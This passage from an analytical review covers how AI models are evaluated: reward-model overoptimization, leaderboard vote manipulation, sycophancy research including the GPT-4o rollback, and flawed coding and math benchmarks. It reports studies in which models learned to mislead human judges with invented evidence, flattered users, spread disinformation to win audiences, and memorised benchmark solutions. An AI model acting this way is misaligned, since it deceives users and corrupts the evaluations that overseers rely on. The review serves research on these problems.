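If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The best of 10 gives a gain of 0.83, while the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66, although its proxy reward is the highest of the three. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

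Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, had about the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Random error of the kind in the ten-variant example can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward rises by a fixed share of any increase in the proxy:

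share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

When the two variances are equal, half of the increase is real, as with the ten variants that differed in quality. The true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. It can fall if the reward model consistently overrates some kinds of answer. In the medicine example, a reward model might score encouragement and detailed plans highly because people like them. Training against it could make a curt chatbot more helpful at first, but further training could make it congratulate every patient and write a plan for every dose.

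Optimising against a flawed reward model does not always make answer quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. This example limits the claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. The harm depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

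### Newer reward models

Replacing the reward model with another method has not removed the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on human comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when training rewards answers for meeting a written list of criteria. On hard medical questions from HealthBench, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

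Current reward models still make errors that optimisation can exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to earn an undeserved high score. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. In the hedge-stripping category, one model did so only 21% of the time, so it might well prefer a medical answer with its warnings removed. Size alone didn't help, since a model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some with 3 or 8 billion.

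More human comparisons do help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons on prompts from Arena. They propose that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. When data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that K should grow no faster than log M, because beyond that point the developer is mostly optimising for the reward model's mistakes.

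The predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments when the labels contained no noise. With noisy labels, the fit was slightly worse, and for the smallest reward model a logarithm fitted as well as the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human raters.

Developers can also collect new human judgements as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the decline but brings a smaller improvement each round. Choosing a reward model by its test accuracy also helps only partly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy predicted performance well in best-of-n selection but was not sufficient for reinforcement learning, where the result also depends on how the reward model fits the rest of the training setup.

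These experiments usually use another model's judgement or an AI judge as the gold standard, so they show how a proxy diverges from its target, but not whether the target is worth pursuing. A model that predicted votes perfectly would still reward flattery if voters liked it. OpenAI encountered this problem with a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### Deliberate manipulation

Selection and training rely on sincere votes, but dishonest developers or voters could also move a ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined how far, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, without interfering with the live site. Individual methods raised some models by up to 15 or 20 places, and a combination of methods raised one by up to 45. Most models moved much less, and even the combination raised only nine by more than ten places.

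These figures don't apply directly to Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues estimate that the effort needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its number of votes, so the main one would take far more. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the data they studied. Models just below a cluster of closely rated competitors are the easiest to move up, because a small change in rating takes them past several others.

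Fleisig and colleagues recommend limiting how many similar models a company can enter at once and giving groups of prompts equal weight, so that a large number of similar prompts can't dominate the result. They also tested a version of the Bradley–Terry calculation that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this version, the largest boost from one type of manipulation fell from 15 places to 8, although the average possible boost rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

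A leaderboard can also guard against vote fraud by looking for accounts whose votes consistently help one model and by requiring voters to log in and verify their identity. Large-scale fraud would then need many people to cooperate, but some honest visitors would probably stop voting.

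## Do highly rated answers serve people's interests?

Honest voters who read both answers carefully can still pick the one that leaves them worse off. Using their votes to measure alignment assumes that people know what is good for them, that they vote accordingly, and that a model is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they vote for.

Votes are a reasonable starting point for judging whether answers serve people's interests. Most adults know their own circumstances better than a developer does, and someone who prefers a shorter answer is usually better off with one. But a vote can go against the voter's interests if the voter believes something false or can't detect an error, or if the answer's appeal soon wears off. The answer may also harm someone other than the voter.

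### Preferences and well-being

According to the preference-satisfaction account of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This account lets people decide what is good for them, but a vote doesn't necessarily express what they want. The patient in the medicine example wants both to stop taking the medicine and to stay well, and probably cares more about staying well. A vote for Answer B expresses a preference between two texts, based on a mistaken belief about what would happen if the patient followed each one.

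The informed-preference account avoids this problem by counting only what people would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well. It is harder to apply when the facts don't settle what someone should want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses proposals to "launder" preferences by correcting for biases, or to exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction. It objects that each proposal has to rely on an idea of what is good that doesn't come from the preferences themselves. A smoker's craving and a runner's urge to train may be equally strong and well informed, so calling only the craving a distortion requires a view about what is good for people.

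Even a well-informed wish may have little to do with the life of the person who has it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing of them again. If the stranger recovers, the wish comes true, but this doesn't seem to benefit the person who had it. Votes on political questions often express similar wishes about how other people's lives should go.

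Objective accounts hold that some things, such as health or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. This is close to what Gabriel means by interests, though he argues for values as the goal of alignment. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds his definition of values too vague to put into practice. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not just means to something else. A person who picks the blunter answer because they want honesty from an adviser is applying a value, while someone who casts the same vote because they are in a hurry may not be.

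### Errors that raters can't see

People who want correct answers can't reliably vote for them if they can't tell which answers are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training on human preferences affects people's ability to tell. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model built from Arena votes. They then asked 35 people to judge whether answers it gave before and after the training were correct. The judges had three minutes per question and earned more when they were right.

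After the training, people accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. The trained model's arguments for its wrong answers used selective or invented evidence and contained subtle fallacies.

Wen and colleagues found a similar result in programming. The judges were ten students who had ten minutes per program and typically checked it with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Training raised the judges' approval by 14.3 points, again with little improvement in correctness. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some that were partly wrong passed every test the judges wrote.

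These were small models from 2023, and the judges worked under time pressure. But Arena visitors get no bonus for being right and may spend less than three minutes, which may help explain why Arena votes are only weakly related to factual accuracy.

More careful ratings did not solve the problem in this experiment. Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a second reward model, built from the judgements of people who had no time limit. The judges' error rate on that model's answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. A reward model only approximates its raters' judgements, so the result doesn't show that unhurried people would have accepted the answers.

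### Sycophancy

People can also prefer a worse answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In 2023, a team led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing answer that matched the user's opinion over a correct one. Training on such preferences can make a model more agreeable and less accurate.

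OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

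OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the users' reactions. Two days after the rollout, it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches even when user tests look good.

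The episode shows that user approval can help a harmful update get released, but user feedback was also part of the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw it. One possible explanation for both is that a single flattering reply is pleasant, and people notice the pattern only when they see many such replies or compare them with other users'. OpenAI gives no figures for how strongly the early users preferred the update.

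### Experiments on flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both how people rate flattering answers and how those answers affect them. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

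The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a written scenario and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with either an affirming or a critical chatbot. Compared with the critical group, those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

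When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Participants trusted a reply less when told that an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but this didn't detectably weaken the reply's effect on their judgement.

Participants in these experiments clearly preferred the affirming answers, but it is less clear that those answers harmed them. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the affirming live chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without one, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much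 from criticism. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that didn't chat and reached a more reassuring result. About 1,500 Americans each made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. If users took those arguments at face value, the chats should have pushed people with opposite leanings further apart.

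The chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It also made answers more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, in tasks that had a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

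Conlon and Schwardmann told another version of the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%. With that version, the gap was about the same as with no chat, so the extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the convergence. Users also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. The differences were tiny, but they count against the idea that people always want more flattery.

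The two studies are compatible. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred affirmation to outright disapproval, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's did not want more affirmation than an ordinary chatbot already gives. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks also involved small sums and strangers, and people may find it easier to change an investment than to accept blame in a quarrel with a friend. High ratings remain poor evidence that advice about a personal conflict helped.

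### Appeal that fades

A rating given right after a conversation can also overstate how much the person will like the chatbot later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship with the user.

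In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful. Users of the warm versions became more attached to them and reported more sadness when conversations ended, but four weeks of chatting brought no discernible benefit to their mental health or social lives.

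Moderately warm versions were the most popular, and very warm ones put people off. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people like validation, but only up to a point. People also became most attached to the moderate versions, so a developer who tuned a chatbot for ratings would end up close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports another British trial, in which 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's, and it had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation.

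People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale of whether it had made them feel better, than people who hadn't followed it. The difference was just as large in the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Without that group, the ratings would have looked like evidence that advice on personal problems works.

Ratings from ordinary use raise a similar concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) checked 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that they might distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead to actions that didn't reflect the user's values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds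 got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, and one cluster of conversations included the phrase "it wasn't me". The analysis mostly detects potential harm, because transcripts rarely show what users did next. The people who rate conversations may also differ from other users. Even so, the pattern suggests that a thumbs-up doesn't reliably mean a conversation did the user good.

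### Costs to other people

Sometimes a highly rated answer serves the user and harms someone else. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, the person waiting for an apology didn't rate the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and the partner or relative didn't rate those answers either. Even if each user's vote perfectly expressed that user's interests, adding up the votes would leave out the interests of these other people.

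The problem can get worse when models compete for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and measured how the models' messages changed.

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
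| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misleading messages appeared even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real voters would respond. The increases are relative to each starting rate, so most posts can still be accurate after a 188.6% rise from a low rate. Populist rhetoric is a political style that some people would not consider a fault. The rises in deception and disinformation are more clearly bad, and they harm both the audience and people who never saw the messages but have to live with the election result.

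*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about engagement and misinformation online, and asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the well-being of others. Preference measures favour the user by default because they collect only the user's rating.

### Paternalism

The main objection to discounting people's choices is that it is paternalistic. An adult may simply want encouragement after a bad day. A company that withholds what its users like because it thinks something else is better for them replaces their judgement with its own. Although Sharma and colleagues are concerned about harmful conversations, they also argue that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower the user, even when this is meant to help.

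The objection applies more strongly to imposing an answer than to measuring an answer's effects. Scoring Answer A above Answer B doesn't override the patient's decision about the medicine, because the patient can still ignore Answer A. But if every developer trained on such scores, people who wanted an answer like B might no longer find a chatbot that offered it.

Many corrections can be made without deciding what a good life is. Invented evidence, factual errors and undisclosed risks get in the way of what users want, so a measure that penalises these flaws serves users' own goals. The hard cases involve people who know the facts and still want to be told they are right.

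Anyone measuring interests in those cases has to decide who gets to define them. Relying on preferences doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to choose which preferences count. When OpenAI let thumbs-up ratings outweigh its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, it was judging what mattered. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and letting users choose a chatbot's personality would give them some of the decision. But those who prefer flattery could choose it, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that many of them would consider it objective advice.

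*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, rather than people's preferences. It also disputes that rational people simply maximise the satisfaction of their preferences. The people affected by a system would negotiate and agree on its standards, so different systems could serve people with different aims. This would avoid both following preferences without restriction and imposing a single official view of the good.

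Pharmacists already follow role-based standards. They don't need to know what makes a customer's life go well to know that they must warn about stopping certain medicines suddenly, even if the customer wants reassurance. Such standards can also protect third parties, as when they require a mediator to hear both sides.

The proposal is less developed for general-purpose chatbots. Pharmacists' standards come from long experience, and regulators enforce them, whereas a chatbot may act as a tutor, a programmer and a confidant in the same hour. Developers now largely write the standards themselves, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. People who disagree about what is good for users will probably also disagree about what an assistant owes them. The role-based approach would measure alignment against a reference set whose authority comes from the negotiation.

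### Later and better-informed ratings

Asking people for their opinion later, or after giving them more information, would correct some of the errors and still leave the judgment to them. Kirk and colleagues' results support this, since a developer who asked in the fourth week would have found that most of the warm versions' advantage had disappeared. In the medicine example, a patient could rate both answers after reading a pharmacist's comments, or wait six months and then rate the advice they followed.

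A later rating still depends on the patient knowing what caused the outcome. A patient who stops treatment too quickly and feels ill may think the original illness has come back and be grateful to the chatbot for its support. Patients may also never learn what good advice prevented. Researchers can detect such effects by using a comparison group, as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, even when no individual can.

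An answer can also change the standard by which people later judge it. Participants who talked to the affirming chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment came away more convinced that they were right. If that conviction lasted, they would probably still approve of the advice months later, even if following it had ended a friendship. People who regret following advice may also have stopped using the chatbot by the time the developer asks for follow-up ratings, which would bias those ratings upwards.

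### Scoring well-being directly

Researchers can measure how an answer affects people instead of relying on their opinion of it. In a randomised trial reported by the Oxford Internet Institute, nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and were asked to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. Such a trial can show whether a chatbot helps people make better decisions. Medicine suits this approach because doctors largely agree on what a good decision would be.

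Well-being has no such agreed standard. Luettgau and colleagues combined about ten questionnaires on topics such as depression, anxiety, mood and life satisfaction into one score, using a statistical method that extracts what the answers have in common. The score therefore mostly reflects how well people feel. This choice is defensible, but it means that an honest conversation about a failing career counts as harmful if the person leaves it upset, and that benefits that don't improve mood may be missed. The temporary drop in well-being after people discussed their problems could be a harm or just the effect of thinking about something difficult.

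In studies of well-being, the choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of questionnaire. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app with its own chatbot, Sunnie, among American college students. The trial was designed to distinguish between raising students' well-being and protecting them from a decline. If students generally feel worse as exams approach, an app could help by making their scores fall less, yet it would look like a failure in a simple before-and-after comparison.

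Trials take weeks and cost far more than running a model on a list of questions, so some developers grade answers instead. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo introduced in 2025, uses AI judges to score models in seven areas of life, including health, relationships, finances, and faith and spirituality. Such a benchmark can show whether a model's advice fits a particular idea of a good life, but not whether the advice improves anyone's life.

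The benchmark also builds that idea into its scoring by combining scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For two areas, this is the square root of the product of the scores. A model that scored 90 on health and 40 on faith would get √(90 × 40) = 60, while an ordinary average would give 65. The lower figure makes sense to someone who thinks a good life needs both. A reader who sees no place for faith in a chatbot's advice would drop that area and give the model 90.

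Sharma and colleagues try to avoid deciding what makes a good life by judging each conversation against the user's own values. Their measure still assumes that acting on one's own values is good, so it would not penalize a chatbot for helping a selfish person act selfishly if that person understood the facts. An AI system must also infer from the conversation which judgements are authentically the user's, although many people turn to a chatbot because they haven't yet decided what they value.

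## How well do benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general intelligence measure ability?

Anyone with the answer key to a mathematics test can recheck a model's score. Scoring with a key also doesn't get stricter over time, whereas Arena's voters became harsher.

This consistency makes capability benchmarks more reliable than votes, but it doesn't ensure that they measure ability. Tests that AI companies used to promote new models have contained faulty answer keys, leaked questions and unrealistic tasks.

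### Mathematics

AI models nearly solved FrontierMath, a collection of hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, sooner than most forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released that month, reports a score of 98% on tier 4, the hardest part.

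Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Errors in the answer key then start to matter. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless mathematician would score 96%. A score of 98% would be suspect, because a model could reach it only by matching at least half of the wrong answers, either by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key or by having had access to the key.

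Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. A correct answer is good evidence of ability if it is hard to guess, but a model can sometimes get there by spotting a pattern without showing that the pattern always holds. The choice of problems also limits what a score measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American competition whose writers keep the arithmetic simple because calculators are forbidden. A high score therefore did not predict how well the models of the time could handle larger numbers.

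Proof-based tests require the model to justify every step. Mathematicians can grade the proof, which takes time, or the model can write it in a formal language that a program such as Lean checks. A proof that passes is correct for the statement as written, but someone has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation can make a deep theorem trivial or false.

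Open problems provide the strongest evidence of mathematical ability, because no solution exists for a model to have memorised. GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve some long-standing ones. But these results don't give a success rate, because companies announce the problems that their models solve and usually don't say how many others they tried.

### SWE-bench Verified

Programmers check code by running tests, and SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark built on this idea for about two years. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a fault reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and it has to write a change that passes a set of tests hidden from the model. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that everything else still works.

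OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by filtering 1,699 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers took part, with three reviewing each task. By early 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task on Pylint, a Python code checker, required a function called "get_annotation". The task description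 never mentions that name, so a model that wrote an equivalent function under another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in the mathematics library SymPy, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.

The faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark (82 of 500), well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated. If all the other tasks were sound and nobody could guess the hidden requirements, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A score of 80.9% was therefore already close to the maximum.

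Some models nevertheless passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which could account for up to 6 points of its score. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from three companies to find out what they had memorised. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description. Gemini 3 Flash gave precise details of one repair from only the task's identification number. This shows that all three had seen benchmark material during training, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so the test doesn't show how much of their scores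 came from memory.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but together they may still rank a weaker model above a better one. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a faulty test that a better programming model would fail.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. When Epoch AI upgraded its test set-up in February 2026 and reran the main models, their scores rose significantly. A benchmark result therefore measures a model together with its tools and its limits on reading and writing. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

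### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. By then the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249.

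By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of the 80.3% score must have come from broken ones. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests missed incomplete repairs, which made those tasks too easy to pass. Even if a model passed all of these, about 5 points must have come from tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions. A model could have passed those by luck, by following the project's conventions or by knowing the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

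In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboards would have to publish the results of audits and leakage checks, the hidden requirements in their tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Epoch AI has begun auditing benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October Epoch AI rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked enough information to judge four others.

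An audit can estimate how many tasks are broken, but it takes a lot of skilled work. AI agents have reduced that work because they can now inspect tests and failed attempts in detail. However, OpenAI's agents were more lenient than its engineers, which is a reason to keep people involved.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Poorly constructed benchmarks are common outside coding too. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. A group of 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each remaining paper, the experts answered a fixed set of questions about how the benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to measure.

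Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27.0% relied partly on whatever data was easy to get, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, which makes it more likely that the questions were in the models' training data. Just over half of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

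Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, although a basic standard error takes one line to calculate. If a model scores 80% on 500 independent tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The review makes eight recommendations. Designers should define the quality they want to measure precisely, and test it without adding unrelated difficulties. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, so a model could fail a reasoning problem by misplacing a bracket. Designers should also choose tasks that represent the whole field, disclose the weaknesses of reused data, and guard against contamination. Finally, they should compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the intended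 quality.

Some of the percentages are approximate, because two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies have published on their own websites, including SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests of general intelligence

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. According to MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, OpenAI's launch chart compared this result with the scores of older models run under less favourable conditions. The ARC Prize team, which maintains the test, called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence. Unfamiliar puzzles help separate reasoning from memory, but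 they are only one kind of task.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one composite score. It uses the ability curve from item response theory, giving each model one ability and each benchmark its own difficulty and steepness. The index can compare models tested on different benchmarks, but a single number hides their strengths and weaknesses. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167.

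The choice of benchmarks can also change the result. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, a French comparison, notes that an outdated version of one independent index put Fable ahead 66 to 61, while the current version gave both models 53.

A more principled approach is to ask how many separate abilities the scores reflect. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which explain the correlations between tests by a few abilities that nobody observes directly. With a single ability, the score of model i on benchmark j is

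x_ij = m_j + λ_j f_i + e_ij.

Here m_j is the average score on the benchmark and f_i is the model's general ability. The loading λ_j measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and e_ij covers everything else, including errors in the test. On standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Researchers choose the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations and add more factors if one isn't enough.

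When researchers apply this method to language models, one dominant factor tends to explain most of the differences, and it is tempting to call that factor general intelligence. Kearns argues that it is largely a proxy for size. Language models differ enormously in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and larger models do better at almost everything. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.7 with each other and at 0.8 with the logarithm of model size. Among models of equal size, the correlation between the benchmarks would be only

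(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.17.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, explicitly includes size, which affects several separate abilities. These abilities produce the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns tested the model on Open LLM Leaderboard results for BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of tasks, the dominant factor disappeared. The model described the data more simply than ordinary factor models and predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than methods that extrapolate from trends in size.

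If larger models are better at most things, the dominant factor in benchmark scores is still useful for predicting what a model can do, even if it mostly reflects size. But it doesn't show that models have a single underlying ability, and its strength depends on which models are in the sample. The factor will tend to be stronger on a leaderboard that mixes tiny models with huge ones than in a group of similar-sized models.

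Kearns also suggests that many imperfect benchmarks together should give a better estimate than any one of them, by the law of large numbers. That works as far as their errors are independent. If each benchmark has an error variance of v and any two errors correlate at ρ, the average of n benchmarks has an error variance of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, averaging even a thousand benchmarks would leave about 30% of the error variance of a single one. Contamination can cause such shared errors, because training on a large collection of public test questions may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once.

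### Judging whether the work is usable

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers came from only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the share may be lower for current models.

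FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, includes this judgement in its score. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they look after, each spending over 40 hours per task. The criteria cover whether a change works, follows the project's conventions, reuses existing code and includes tests that would catch real faults. Some criteria are blocking, and a change that fails any of these scores zero.

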